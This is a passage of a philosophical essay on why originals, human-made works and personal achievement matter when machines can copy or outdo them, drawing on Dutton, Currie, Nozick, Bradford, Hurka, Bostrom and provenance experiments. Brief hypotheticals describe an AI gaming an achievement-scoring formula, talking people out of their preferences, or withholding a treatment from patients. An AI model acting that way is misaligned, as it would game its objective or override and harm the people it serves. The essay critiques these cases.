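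People can still admire an achievement after learning what it really was. *Art Forgers and the Deconstruction of Genius* (Taylor, 2021) describes how viewers mostly praised the German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi's brilliance when the American television programme *60 Minutes* profiled him in 2014. But sometimes there is very little to admire. The London Review of Books reports that three men with no artistic training used a Black and Decker drill to carve a head in the style of Modigliani. After it turned up in a canal in Livorno, the eminent critic Cesare Brandi detected an interior light in it. Cases like this lend some support to Koestler's suspicion that critics praise the artist's name. They show that experts can imagine an achievement where there is none, but not that achievements are irrelevant.

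If Dutton is right, an AI should not hang the secret duplicate, but he gives no reason against hanging the labelled one. The labelled copy may keep most of what matters. A recording that doesn't misrepresent the performance lets people admire a pianist they have never met, so a perfect, labelled copy should let them admire what Vermeer did. Dutton's argument supports telling the truth about origins much more clearly than it supports keeping the original canvas.

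A new picture honestly labelled "made by AI" misrepresents nothing, but it may not be anyone's achievement. Dutton thought record sleeves might one day credit engineers for altering the tempo, and listeners could then admire that skill instead. But he also connected admiration with difficulty. Walton had remarked to him that even a believer who sees God's hand in the Grand Canyon can hardly call it an achievement, since it was too easy for God. An AI that makes a fine picture in four seconds is a similar case. People can enjoy the picture, and perhaps admire whoever built the AI. It is less clear why the limits that make a work impressive have to be human ones, and an AI that struggled for months with a real artistic problem would be a harder case for Dutton.

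Dutton cites a related argument from the musicologist Leonard Meyer and says that the philosopher Colin Radford made a similar one in "Fakes" (1978). Meyer held that a later composer might *do* again what Beethoven did in his late works but could not *achieve* it again, because Beethoven had already made the discovery. By this standard, a perfect duplicate only repeats an achievement, however it is labelled. An AI that wrote another late Beethoven quartet would be imitating him, even if it was open about doing so, but it could still make discoveries of its own.

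### Does the original object matter?

In *An Ontology of Art* (1989), Gregory Currie held that a work of art is a type of action rather than an object, roughly that of arriving at a certain pattern by a certain route, and that any correct copy could present it. In his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Art works, ontology of* (1998), he argued that original paintings seem indispensable only because good copies are hard to make. By comparison, nobody needs to read a novel in the author's handwriting. Currie expected that if perfect copies of paintings became common, the originals would lose their aura, although collectors might keep paying for them as they do for manuscripts.

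On this theory, visitors who see a duplicate that an AI made from a Vermeer are seeing the Vermeer, whether or not it is labelled, although hiding its origin would still deceive them. However, it matters how the AI came to make the picture. The same Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry imagines a twentieth-century composer, Jones, who writes Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata note for note without knowing that Beethoven wrote it. Some philosophers say that Jones has composed a different work, since his might be influenced by Brahms or be a protest against atonal music, and Beethoven's could not. By the same reasoning, an AI that happened to paint the *View of Delft* without knowing of Vermeer would have made a work of its own, and the label should say so.

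Currie (2021), in *The agency in art*, now accepts that the theory went too far, and is content to say that a painting by Duccio hangs in the National Gallery. He still thinks people need some understanding of how a work came about to appreciate it. The encyclopedia article *Art, Ontology of* objects to his older view on the grounds that people don't treat copies of a painting as the painting. People say a painting is deteriorating when the original's paint deteriorates, however many good copies exist. This objection isn't decisive, because Currie was predicting what people would do once perfect copies were common, but the evidence so far doesn't support his prediction. Adler (2023), in *Artificial Authenticity*, reports that the Van Gogh Museum sells three-dimensional replicas so convincing that each carries an unbreakable seal, and she thinks copies often make people want the original more.

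Mark Sagoff gives a reason to keep an original even when a perfect copy exists. According to Light's *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, Sagoff holds that people value one object far above another because a different process produced it. He also thought the repair of Michelangelo's *Pietà* would have been worth less if the restorers had done it secretly to fool visitors. So labeling a duplicate honestly makes it better, but not equal to the original. His view implies less about a picture that an AI creates rather than copies, because a process can be different without being worse.

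Carolyn Korsmeyer argues that originals matter because they put us in contact with the past. Matthes, in *Authenticity and the Aesthetic Experience of History*, calls the central idea the "transitivity of touch", meaning that a person who touches an old thing joins a chain leading back to the hand that made it. This account fits the grandmother's quilt best. A perfect duplicate lacks the chain whether or not anybody knows, and labeling it as a duplicate would also take away the thrill. An AI's new picture has no such chain, at least until people have looked after it for a few generations.

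Matthes doubts that touch explains so much. If it did, Lincoln's socks should draw the same crowds as the Gettysburg Address. He also describes a science museum in Vermont where visitors press buttons to hear fabricated sounds of the local wildlife from earlier periods, which can make them feel transported to another time. A clock dealer in New Orleans likes patina because it reminds him of the past, but when he has to clean a very dirty clock, he fakes a new patina. Matthes concludes that honest replicas might help a ruined city like Palmyra a good deal. These examples show that contact isn't enough to produce the thrill, and that people can experience history without it. But contact may still matter, and Matthes himself expects that the crowd around the Mona Lisa would leave if it turned out to be a fake.

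### Is authenticity only a convention?

Adler, a law professor, objects more broadly that the art market depends on a norm of authenticity that is often arbitrary and ultimately "a mutually agreed upon fiction".

Adler's best example is a neon sculpture by Glenn Ligon that spells out the word "America". The Whitney Museum in New York wanted it for a 2011 exhibition, but it belonged to Tate Modern in London and ran on British voltage. Ligon pointed out that the Brooklyn company that had made it could make another. The Whitney showed the new one as "on loan" from the Tate, with the words "exhibition copy" tucked into the wall text, and the Tate took its own down while the copy was on display. If anyone else ordered the same sign from the same company, they would own only a neon sign, whereas another work by Ligon has sold for almost $4 million. Adler says the value of a work by Andy Warhol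 can swing from millions of dollars to zero and back, depending on whose definition of "real" prevails.

If she is right, an AI might treat the wish for an original like a taste for a fashionable brand, and help people get over it. The best reply is that conventions determine what an artist has to contribute, but not who contributed it. Ligon designed the sculpture and suggested the copy. By Dutton's standard, visitors to the Whitney did see his achievement, and the museum told them, though very discreetly, what they were looking at. A stricter convention might require artists to bend their own neon, but no convention could make van Meegeren a seventeenth-century painter. It may well be unclear whether some works count as real Warhols, but the distinction is still real in the clear cases.

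The Brooklyn Rail's *In Defense of Faking It* (2014) quotes a reader who imagines that somebody finds a fifth Ballade by Chopin, greater than the fourth. He might weep for joy and spend long hours learning it, but if it proved to be a fake by some unknown genius, he would "probably feel betrayed". He would have bought nothing, and anyone could print the score, so the rules of the art market don't explain his reaction, but a false belief about who wrote the music easily does.

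Adler's objection does succeed against evidence from prices. Prices depend on scarcity and on rules dealers agree on among themselves, so an AI couldn't work out how much people care about art being made by humans from the $195 million someone paid for a Warhol.

The reply to her also implies that if a company in Brooklyn can make Ligon's sculpture for him, a machine presumably can too, which some artists will dislike. Irvin (2005), in *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, argues that artists are the authors of their work because they bear ultimate responsibility for its objectives, whereas the nature of forgery fixes a forger's main objectives in advance. So Elaine Sturtevant, who openly made near-exact copies of other artists' work, can be an author even though a forger isn't. By this test, someone who decides what a picture is for and gets an AI to paint it could be its author,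 but someone who asks the AI for "something nice" probably isn't.

### A landscape has no author

Elliot needed only one point from art, that two identical things can differ in worth because their histories differ. The forgery debate gives that point a fair amount of support. Smith's disappointment is reasonable even though he can't hear the difference.

But Dutton cares about history because people want to know what somebody achieved, and a dune is not anyone's achievement. He borrows John Dewey's example of people who enjoy an object they believe is a primitive artefact, then learn that it is an accident of nature. They can still call it angular or fragile, but not witty or economical. Currie similarly says that a sunset has no style, because nobody made it. A company that replaced wild dunes with a perfect replica would therefore not be misrepresenting an earlier maker's work. If anything,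 the replica would do better by Dutton's standard, because it would be a remarkable feat of engineering.

Goodman's argument applies to landscapes as long as restorations are imperfect, since people can learn to notice signs like the even spacing of Elliot's mountain ash. The argument fails for perfectly restored dunes, as it does for perfect forgeries of Vermeer. Only the general form of Sagoff's view applies to landscapes, because people want a painting to come from a human process and a wild forest to come from a natural one.

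Land can also recover in ways that a painting can't. Light describes clean-ups that activate micro-organisms already in the soil, so that the ground more or less cleans itself. The choice between a damaged original and a copy is therefore less stark for land than for a painting.

Korsmeyer's account fits landscapes best, and she applies it to places as well as to art. Someone who touches a thousand-year-old oak is in contact with the distant past, whether or not the oak has an author. Since the contact would be just as good if a monk had planted the oak, a defender of natural-origin value has to add that it is good for some things to have come about without us. Cases of forgery are not evidence for or against that claim.

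## Whether doing things yourself matters when a machine does them better

Dutton's listener cares about what a pianist did, but it matters to the pianist too. She might want to have played Liszt at full speed even if nobody ever heard the tape. The grandmother might want to have made a quilt, whatever her grandson thinks of it. A welfare-optimising AI that always told the truth about where things came from would satisfy Dutton, but it could leave people with very little to do because it would do everything sooner and better. Would that be bad for them?

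### Nozick's machines

The usual starting point is a thought experiment about people who do nothing at all. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you thought you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached. You would choose your experiences from a large library, coming out briefly every two years to choose more. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't have to stay out for their sake. Nozick thought we would refuse, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

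Nozick suggested three things that matter to people besides their experiences. People want to *do* certain things, and often want the experience only because they want to do the thing. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the experience machine's tank isn't brave or kind or witty or anything else. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

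Nozick did not say that nobody should ever plug in. In a second version, from 1989, he allowed that a short stay might be pleasant or instructive. His question was whether a whole life on the machine could be the best life there is. He also denied that the machine's only fault is to leave some desires unfulfilled. Connection with reality matters whether or not people want it, he said, and that is why they want it. This puts him closer to Parfit's objective list theories than to the desire-fulfilment ones. (Psychologists have since surveyed people about versions of the choice.)

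Refusing to enter the tank is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because a person in the tank is deluded as well as passive, and you could refuse because of the delusion alone. When an AI cures a disease while the researchers look on, nobody is deluded, since the patients really recover and the researchers know that the AI found the cure.

Nozick briefly described a device much more like this AI. His "result machine" produces in the real world any result that you would have produced. He was disturbed by such machines' "living of our lives for us", and suggested that perhaps people want to live their lives actively, themselves, but he took the suggestion no further. The experience machine gives good reason to think that seeming to do something is a poor substitute for doing it. Showing that letting a machine do it is also worse requires a theory of what is good about doing things oneself.

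### What makes something an achievement

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product needn't be worth anything. Hillary and Tenzing's climb of Everest was a great achievement, even though standing on the summit does nobody any good. Difficulty is relative to the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement excludes flukes. In *Failure*, Bradford gives the example of Charlie, a novice golfer who swings wildly while facing the wrong way. A passing bird then drops his ball into the hole.

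Difficulty is an odd component of anything good, since people mostly try to avoid it. Bradford explains its value with perfectionism, the theory that a good life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities, among which she counts reason and the will. Difficult activities exercise the will because they take effort, and competent ones exercise reason. She thinks exercising both together towards one outcome is worth more than exercising them separately.

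If this is right, an achievement keeps its value even when a machine could have produced the same result instantly. The quilt still takes the grandmother as much effort and skill as it would have before the machine existed. Bradford points out that people bake bread and brew beer at home although they could easily get better bread and beer elsewhere, and that they do this in their leisure time, when they choose activities for their own sake. That is fairly good evidence that people value some difficulty, though home bakers may also do it because they like the smell.

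Laundry is the obvious counterexample to Bradford's theory. Washing your clothes with a washboard would be very difficult, and you surely have no reason to start. Bradford answers that you have stronger reasons to meet your obligations and pursue more valuable achievements. An AI that met all your obligations for you would weaken this answer, because it would remove one of the main reasons against using the washboard, and washing clothes by hand would become more sensible. Roughly the same thing has already happened with bread, which people still bake at home although they can buy it, but some people will take the conclusion about laundry as a refutation of Bradford's theory.

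What a person is trying to do also matters. In *Failure*, Bradford describes three marathon runners: Frida aims to place, Georgia to run at least as fast as last year, and Henry to get round without walking. Coming 564th could be a success for Georgia and a failure for Frida. Similarly, a mathematician who wants to be the first to prove a theorem fails if an AI proves it before her, but one who wants to prove it herself can still succeed afterwards.

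Thomas Hurka offers a way to measure what people on the experience machine lose. In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, he argues that they lack a "rational connection to reality". Such connections include knowledge, in which a person's mind fits the world, and achievement, in which she makes the world fit her mind. Neither can be a matter of luck. To compare achievements, he gives each goal a person achieves one unit of value, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it.

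Suppose the grandmother makes her quilt from a patchwork top and a padded backing, and each of those takes two smaller tasks. The smaller tasks are worth one unit each, the top and the backing three each, and the finished quilt seven, for a total of seventeen. Seven unrelated tasks would be worth only seven. If she asks a machine for a quilt, she gets one unit. If the machine does only the four small tasks, and they no longer count as hers, she loses more than the four units they were worth. The top and the backing are then worth one unit each and the quilt three, so her total falls from seventeen to five.

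Nobody should build this formula into an AI, because the AI could raise the grandmother's score by making quilting needlessly complicated. Giving little value to repetitive sub-tasks, as Hurka suggests, would only lead the AI to invent more varied ones. Still, the formula captures something people notice when they delegate, which is that a project can keep its overall plan and lose most of what made it worth doing.

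None of this makes the machine's mere existence important, but Hurka thinks the value of an activity can also depend on what it produces. He borrows Parfit's example of someone who spends a lifetime working to preserve Venice. If those efforts save Venice, the person's life and activities are better, and Hurka thinks this is partly because Venice is worth saving. For the same reason, he thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods. If people could grow food and cure diseases by pushing a button, someone who still farmed or practiced medicine the old way would lose the extra value that comes from feeding or curing people.

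Hurka also describes this lost good as that of producing good things "that would not otherwise exist", which isn't quite the same. A doctor might treat a patient by the old methods when a machine could cure him at the push of a button. She does cure him, but his recovery would hardly have differed without her, because someone else would have pushed the button. The same is true of a lifeguard who rescues a swimmer while a colleague is on duty, yet people still say that she saved the swimmer. The doctor may therefore keep more of her achievement than Hurka allows. However, the lifeguard is presumably as fast as her colleague, whereas the doctor may be much slower than the machine, in which case the patient stays ill longer for the sake of her achievement.

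### Games and unnecessary obstacles

Hurka built his argument on Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue in which Aesop's idle grasshopper defends play against work. Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”*, 2026). The player has a goal that one could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there. The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible, and Suits calls this acceptance the lusory attitude.

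This attitude separates players from people who have no choice. In Hurka's example, a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game. He would be if he had the machine and still harvested by hand because he enjoyed the challenge. An AI that could do everything would therefore turn a great deal of work into play. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) calls such activities "games by default", and includes building your own house and doing scientific research among them. Suits had already imagined a utopia in which one character could order houses telepathically, but builds them by carpentry because that takes more skill.

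A machine that does the task better doesn't threaten a game, because a game needs there to be an easier method that its rules forbid. Suits argued that you can't really win a game without playing it, or play it without obeying the rules, so if an AI puts the ball in the hole for you, you have neither won nor played a round of golf.

Suits thought playing games would be the supreme good in utopia. Hurka thinks it is one good among many, and John Tasioulas, in his reply to Hurka, holds that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. If Tasioulas is right, we have even less to fear from a machine that plays better, because nobody has to be the best at a game to play it.

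The grandmother, though, doesn't fit Suits's definition. She wants to give her grandson something she made, so sewing the quilt herself is necessary to her goal. The sewing would be an obstacle chosen for its own sake if she only wanted a warm quilt on a bed and had arbitrarily ruled out machines.

### Achievement in a partly automated job

Machines can take over parts of a job long before they can do everything. In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that this creates "achievement gaps", where people lose opportunities for achievement that their work used to give them. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter 2024) explains that they judge an achievement by the value of the output, the worker's causal contribution to it, the effort and sacrifice it took, and whether the worker acted voluntarily. They think automation threatens all of these except voluntariness.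 How badly depends on whether the worker ends up supervising the machines, maintaining them or taking orders from them. Their example of taking orders is an Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route that an algorithm has planned and doesn't dare to second-guess it.

Scripter replies that there can be gaps in achievement in some places without any overall loss. To prove that people will achieve less in total, Danaher and Nyholm would have to show that automation removes more opportunities for achievement than it creates, which is an empirical question that philosophers can't settle. Scripter also thinks that the warehouse worker has lost autonomy rather than achievement. This seems right, because collecting parcels was never much of an achievement, but the worker used to have some say over the route.

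But Scripter's reply works only while there are new tasks for people to take up. Scripter deliberately considers only paid work and makes no forecast. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, whom Scripter also discusses, worry that full automation would create what they call "striving gaps". They argue that people would lose the chance to form a rational intention to bring about something valuable, as well as the chance to succeed. For example, a person can't very seriously set out to feed a town that will eat just as well without their help.

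### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers the extreme case of this possibility, in which people develop superintelligent AI safely, use it well, and reach a "post-instrumental" condition where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains Bostrom's distinction between two degrees of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do virtually all jobs, and people need a culture that teaches them to use their leisure well. In deep redundancy, much leisure loses its practical purpose too. Tiny robots could keep your body fit while you slept, and an AI could edit new skills into your brain, so you would have no practical reason to go to the gym or an evening class.

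Bostrom thinks much of value would remain even if machines did things better than people. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he lists pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, along with the contemplation of beauty and truth, and artificial purpose. People could create such purpose by setting themselves goals and limiting how they may reach them, as golfers do. He concedes that some people will find these purposes fake, since nobody needs the ball to go into eighteen holes.

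Bostrom also looks for purposes that people don't simply make up for themselves. If you care about a friend, and your friend wants *you* to do a certain thing, you have a real reason to do it and no machine can do it for you. Bostrom admits that this bare version is a bit hokey, but he thinks subtler versions are common. For example, a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept up its traditions. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, adds that a couple might be disappointed to learn that their friend had put no effort into a wedding speech and got it from an AI, even if it was very good.

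In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom makes a similar point about parents. If a robot took a parent's place, did everything better, and looked so similar that nobody noticed, he thinks something might still be lost, because the relationship with that particular person would have ended. The case is much like the secret swap of Elliot's Vermeer. Bostrom also expects some demand for human priests, prostitutes and politicians, however capable the machines are.

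The grandmother's quilt belongs with these cases of human-origin value, which arise because people care who did something. This makes them vulnerable in a way that golf is not. An AI that treated such preferences as errors and gently talked everyone out of them would also remove some of the last things people need from one another. Bostrom wonders whether the dislike of AI companions is just a hang-up of older generations.

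Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh these goods against one another. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a solved world couldn't do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good. He also suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any lack of meaning. Even if they do, an AI deciding how much to take over would need to know how much pleasure makes up for a given loss of meaning, and Bostrom doesn't explain how to work that out.

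### When nobody needs you

Eliezer Yudkowsky was less hopeful about invented purposes in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), an essay about the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its citizens live about four hundred healthy years in great abundance, and superintelligent Minds run their ships and cities. Banks wrote that the one desire the Culture couldn't satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless", so it sends people to improve less advanced civilisations.

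Yudkowsky objects that the Minds could do these good works better and faster. He writes that they don't need the humans, yet "the humans need to be needed". He sees the same flaw in the Narnia stories, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch, although Aslan plainly doesn't need their help. He doesn't think it would help to give people "cute little roles" that any Mind could perform better in an instant. Games don't satisfy him either, because they have no lasting consequences. He also doesn't think that rescuing others can give life a lasting meaning, because eventually there will be no one left to rescue.

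Yudkowsky's solution is to keep superintelligences from taking part in human life, or to give new human-level minds different emotions so that being outclassed doesn't trouble them. He would like existing people to grow more capable at a pace that suits them and remain the main characters. His essay "Free to Optimize" considers what an AI could do to leave them room for this. One reader replied that somebody would choose to grow as fast as possible and would soon make everyone else superfluous. That seems a serious problem, because this person would then take the place of the Minds that Yudkowsky wanted to remove.

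The criticism of cute little roles is convincing for jobs. A person has good reason to feel patronised if a Mind could do her job better and she knows that someone created it to keep her busy. The criticism applies much less to the parent or the wedding guest, since a Mind couldn't do what they do. Yudkowsky might answer that speeches and bedtime stories are not a destiny, but Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's book observes that most people already aren't transforming society and are just getting by. If their lives are meaningful anyway, it may be enough for people to matter to somebody.

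### Helicopters, hollow purposes and the people who pay

People still climb mountains that machines can carry them up. Everest is the standard example, but lower peaks with cable cars are a better one, because flying a helicopter up Everest is itself an achievement. Bradford notes that it is so hard that only one pilot had done it when she wrote, in a 2005 flight. The peaks with cable cars show that an easier method needn't spoil a harder one when the goal has no value apart from the pursuit. They show much less about medicine, where the goal is a cure that patients are waiting for.

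Astral Codex Ten doubts that even sport would survive in a solved world. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift next year, a weightlifting contest would mostly test who had followed the programme. This worry is reasonable for weightlifting but less so for football, where gusts of wind and other accidents would keep the result uncertain.

The reviewer also finds some of Bostrom's purposes "gimmicky". In one scheme, person A arranges to be sad unless person B climbs Everest, so that B has someone to save. This purpose feels hollow because A adopted the preference only to give B something to do. The couple at the wedding, by contrast, want their friend's own words and would want them even if he had plenty of other things to do. An AI can respect wishes like theirs where it finds them, but if it created such wishes to keep people occupied, it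 would again be assigning people minor roles.

Bostrom briefly mentions another way to make purposes feel real, which is to set aside zones without utopia's protections, where a climber who fell would really die. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if the climber lies in a crevasse shouting that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. If the AI rescues her, she was never in much danger, but if it doesn't, it lets her die to honor a decision she has taken back.

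Unlike the climber, who chose the risk, cancer patients would suffer for someone else's sense of purpose if an AI held back a treatment so that scientists could have the satisfaction of discovering it. Bostrom says that getting rid of the bad things in life might be reason enough for utopia. Hurka recalls Moore's view that compassion for real pain is a greater good than compassion for imaginary pain, although the best possible world would have no real pain. Someone can agree with Moore and still think it monstrous to keep people in pain so that others can be compassionate. Similarly, someone can accept that the scientists would lose something valuable and still want the AI to release the treatment today.

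Yudkowsky dislikes the Minds, but he agrees that people in need of rescue should get it as fast as possible. The grandmother's project leaves no one in need of rescue. She gives up a winter and gets sore hands, and her grandson only has to sleep under his old blanket until spring.

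## Experiments on originals, copies and natural products

Elliot admired the mountain ash less once he learned that foresters had planted it, and Dutton expected his listener to lose interest in a speeded-up piano recording. Much of the case for provenance value depends on reactions like these, so it matters whether other people share them. Psychologists have tried to find out by showing or describing the same object to different people, giving them different accounts of its history, and comparing their ratings. A label effect is the difference in ratings when only the stated origin changes.

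A label's effect on ratings doesn't by itself prove that people see provenance value in something. They may take the word "handmade" as a sign of quality, or of what a dealer would pay. The better experiments specify that two things are identical, or vary one detail of an object's history at a time, to find out why the label changes the rating. No experiment of this kind can show that people are right to prefer the original.

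### Two paintings of the same bridge

George Newman and Paul Bloom ran five experiments for *Art and authenticity* (2012) to find out why people value an original artwork more than an identical duplicate. They tested two explanations. The first, which is close to Dutton's, is that an original results from a unique creative performance. The second is contagion, the idea that an artist's physical contact leaves something of the artist in the object.

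*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two of the experiments. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half of them read that two artists had painted the scene by coincidence, and the other half read that one artist had copied the other's picture. The first group gave the two paintings similar values, while the second valued the copy especially low and the original especially high. Both groups saw the same pictures, so the copy's low value can't be due to its resemblance to another painting. Most of these people would presumably also give full credit to Jones, the imaginary composer of a second *Hammerklavier*.

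The question's weakness is that even Koestler, who thought such preferences snobbish, could have given the same answers, because he knew what collectors pay. Jarrett replies that appealing to society's valuation leaves that valuation unexplained, since somebody must have valued originals in the first place. That's a fair account of how the market arose, but it doesn't show how many of the 180 cared about originals themselves.

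In the last of the five experiments, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the bronze much more if the sculptor had worked on it by hand than if he had relied on machinery, but this made far less difference for the furniture. Newman later worked with Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith on a similar comparison, which the University of Chicago described in *Study finds 'magical contagion' spreads creator's essence to pieces, adding value* (2014). People treated a copy of a tool as equivalent to the original no matter who had made it, but they treated a copy of an artwork that way only if the original artist had made it. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* quotes some of the reasons people gave, including "It is a copy, it has no soul".

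People can feel this way about a canvas without thinking that destroying it would destroy the work of art. In *Beliefs about Experiencing and Destroying Art*, Marsh and Hick (2014) asked 62 people to imagine being a villain who wants to stop anyone from ever experiencing a certain work again. Only about 10 per cent thought that destroying the original *Mona Lisa* would be enough. About 55 per cent thought the villain would also have to destroy every copy and photograph, and the memories of everyone who knew what it looked like. This result supports Currie's theory, on which any correct copy can present the work, more than his critics might expect. But in a second experiment, with 32 people, nearly everyone said that a novel or a piece of music still existed after its original manuscript was lost, while far fewer said that a painting or sculpture still existed after the loss of the original.

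### The maker's touch and the maker's control

In *The Mind in the Object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) propose that people value an art object, or a craft object with some symbolic meaning, because its maker controlled how a personal expression took shape in that particular object. They think touch matters only as a sign of this control. On their theory, a machine can do the physical work without removing this value, as long as each object comes from its own act of expression. They ran six experiments, all with American adults recruited online.

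In one of them, 196 people rated the value of a hand-blown wine glass on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 6.87 when the glasses in the series still varied slightly in shape, and 5.82 when the company had found a technique for making them look identical. Durability had the opposite effect, with an average of 5.97 when it varied and 6.79 when all the glasses were equally durable. A similar experiment with 360 people and a pocket watch found a clear preference for variation in designs made of cultural symbols (7.15 against 5.77), but no significant preference for variation in the watches' accuracy or in designs that were merely pretty. So people seem to want signs of the maker in what an object expresses, but not in how well it works.

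In another experiment, closer to the case of AI, 177 people rated a vase described as one of ten that a company made with fully automated machinery. When a renowned designer had drawn a different design for each vase, the average rating was 7.33, compared with 6.59 when she had drawn one design for the machinery to repeat. When a "creativity algorithm" had designed the vases, different designs averaged 5.71 and repeated ones 6.28, a difference that was not statistically significant. Being one of a kind therefore raised a vase's rating only when a person had designed it. Hardly anyone who read about the algorithm thought they could tell its designs from a human's.

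The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the human designer was famous, and part of her advantage may come from her reputation. Kreuzbauer and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an average vase for the mass market, and neither the type of designer nor the vase's uniqueness made a significant difference. An AI would be wrong to conclude from the premium vases that people want a human to design all their vases.

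The researchers then tested contagion directly. They asked 666 people how much an exact machine-made duplicate of a clay sculpture would be worth compared with the original, on a scale from −5 to 5 where zero means equally valuable. As contagion predicts, the duplicate scored −3.79 if the artist had spent a long time touching the clay, but only −1.31 if he had used a lot of machinery and hardly touched it. Others read about an artist who spends days forming the sculpture in his head and then at most half an hour on the clay, because more touching would spoil it. They still rated the duplicate −3.20, almost as low as the −3.37 for an artist who formed the sculpture in his head and then handled the clay at length.

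This is good evidence that contact isn't necessary, but it isn't decisive. The artist with the low score used machinery and the mental sculptor apparently didn't, so people may have thought that a machine's copy loses less when the original was largely machine-made too.

Two more experiments varied who makes the copy. In the first, 666 people compared a painting with a second one that looked exactly like it. They valued the second almost as much as the first if the same artist had painted both (−0.18 on a scale from −4 to 4), but less if the second was by a skilled craftsman who perfectly understood the painting's meaning (−1.37). *The Vanity of Small Differences*, a philosophical discussion of this research, examines whether people prefer originals because of their rarity or their history. These results support history, since a second painting makes the first less rare whoever paints it.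 They also support Matthes over Bradford on whether a second quilt from the same grandmother could replace the first.

In the second experiment, 663 people read about a picture worth $100,000 that an artist had drawn on a computer and printed only once. A new printout lost about the same amount of value whether the artist or an assistant printed it (−1.75 and −1.67). A copy drawn by hand lost much less if the artist drew it (−0.64) and more if the assistant did (−2.2). Kreuzbauer and colleagues write that the hand-drawn copies contradict the contagion theory. But in their data, the copy that the artist's hand had touched kept the most value, as the theory predicts. Their experiments are fairly good evidence that people care about the maker's part in an object, but weaker evidence about which aspect of it they care about.

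Nobody in these experiments actually bought a vase or gave up a sculpture. Kreuzbauer and colleagues point out that auction houses also sell from descriptions and pictures, but winning bidders have to pay. They call their theory universal, which is premature because the evidence comes only from Americans and one small group of students.

### Children and the copying machine

For *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom studied small children, who know little about auction prices. They showed the children a scientific-looking machine that could apparently copy any object. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in the replicas.

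The children were less willing to accept a duplicate of an attachment object, such as the toy they took to bed every night, than a duplicate of another favourite toy. A quarter of them refused to let the machine copy the attachment object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back afterwards. In a second study, children often valued a possession of Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but they showed no such preference with another kind of valuable object.

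Of all the experiments, this one most resembles an AI's offer of a perfect duplicate. The children believed the offer and had to choose, and they are unlikely to have kept a worn-out bear for its resale value. Some may have doubted that the copy was perfect, or worried that the machine would hurt the toy. But they had no history of their own with the Queen's possession, so they must have valued it for some reason other than comfort at bedtime.

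Still, the bear probably came from a factory, and nothing suggests that the children cared who had sewn it. They valued it because it was theirs, which is provenance value, if it is value at all, but not human-origin value. Similarly, a grandson who had slept under a machine-made quilt for five years might well refuse to swap it for one his grandmother had just finished.

### Effort as a clue to quality

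People may also value the grandmother's quilt because it took her a winter to make. The psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues tested the effect of effort in three experiments in 2004. They told some people that a poem had taken 4 hours to write and others that it had taken 18. People who heard the larger number liked the poem more and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In the second experiment, people tended to prefer whichever of two abstract paintings they believed had taken 26 hours rather than 4. Self-described art experts relied on this information as much as novices did. In the third, people rated a piece of medieval armour higher if they read that the smith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15, and the difference was larger when the picture of the armour was blurred.

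The blurred picture is the most informative part of the experiment, because the photograph's sharpness shouldn't matter much if people value the smith's labour in itself. It should matter if they use the hours to guess at quality they can't see, which is how Kruger and his colleagues explained the result. They called this the effort heuristic, a rule of thumb that more work produces better things. If they are right, most of the effect is like buying hand-sewn quilts because they last longer, and it should largely disappear when people know that two objects are perfect duplicates.

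Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Ziano and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in 2023. They confirmed the result for the paintings but didn't find the effect for the poem, and a revised attempt with the poem was inconclusive.

Other researchers have found that the rule of thumb is easy to change. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, presented people with the idea either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent, and found that what people inferred from the artist's effort was "highly malleable". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, studied twenty everyday, amateur drawings and reported an "effort-derogation effect", in which effort counts against the work. An AI shouldn't infer from this that people want others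 to toil for them. These experiments also don't test Bradford's claim about effort, because she was writing about what effort does for the person who makes it, and they asked only the audience.

### Natural food, and water with its minerals put back

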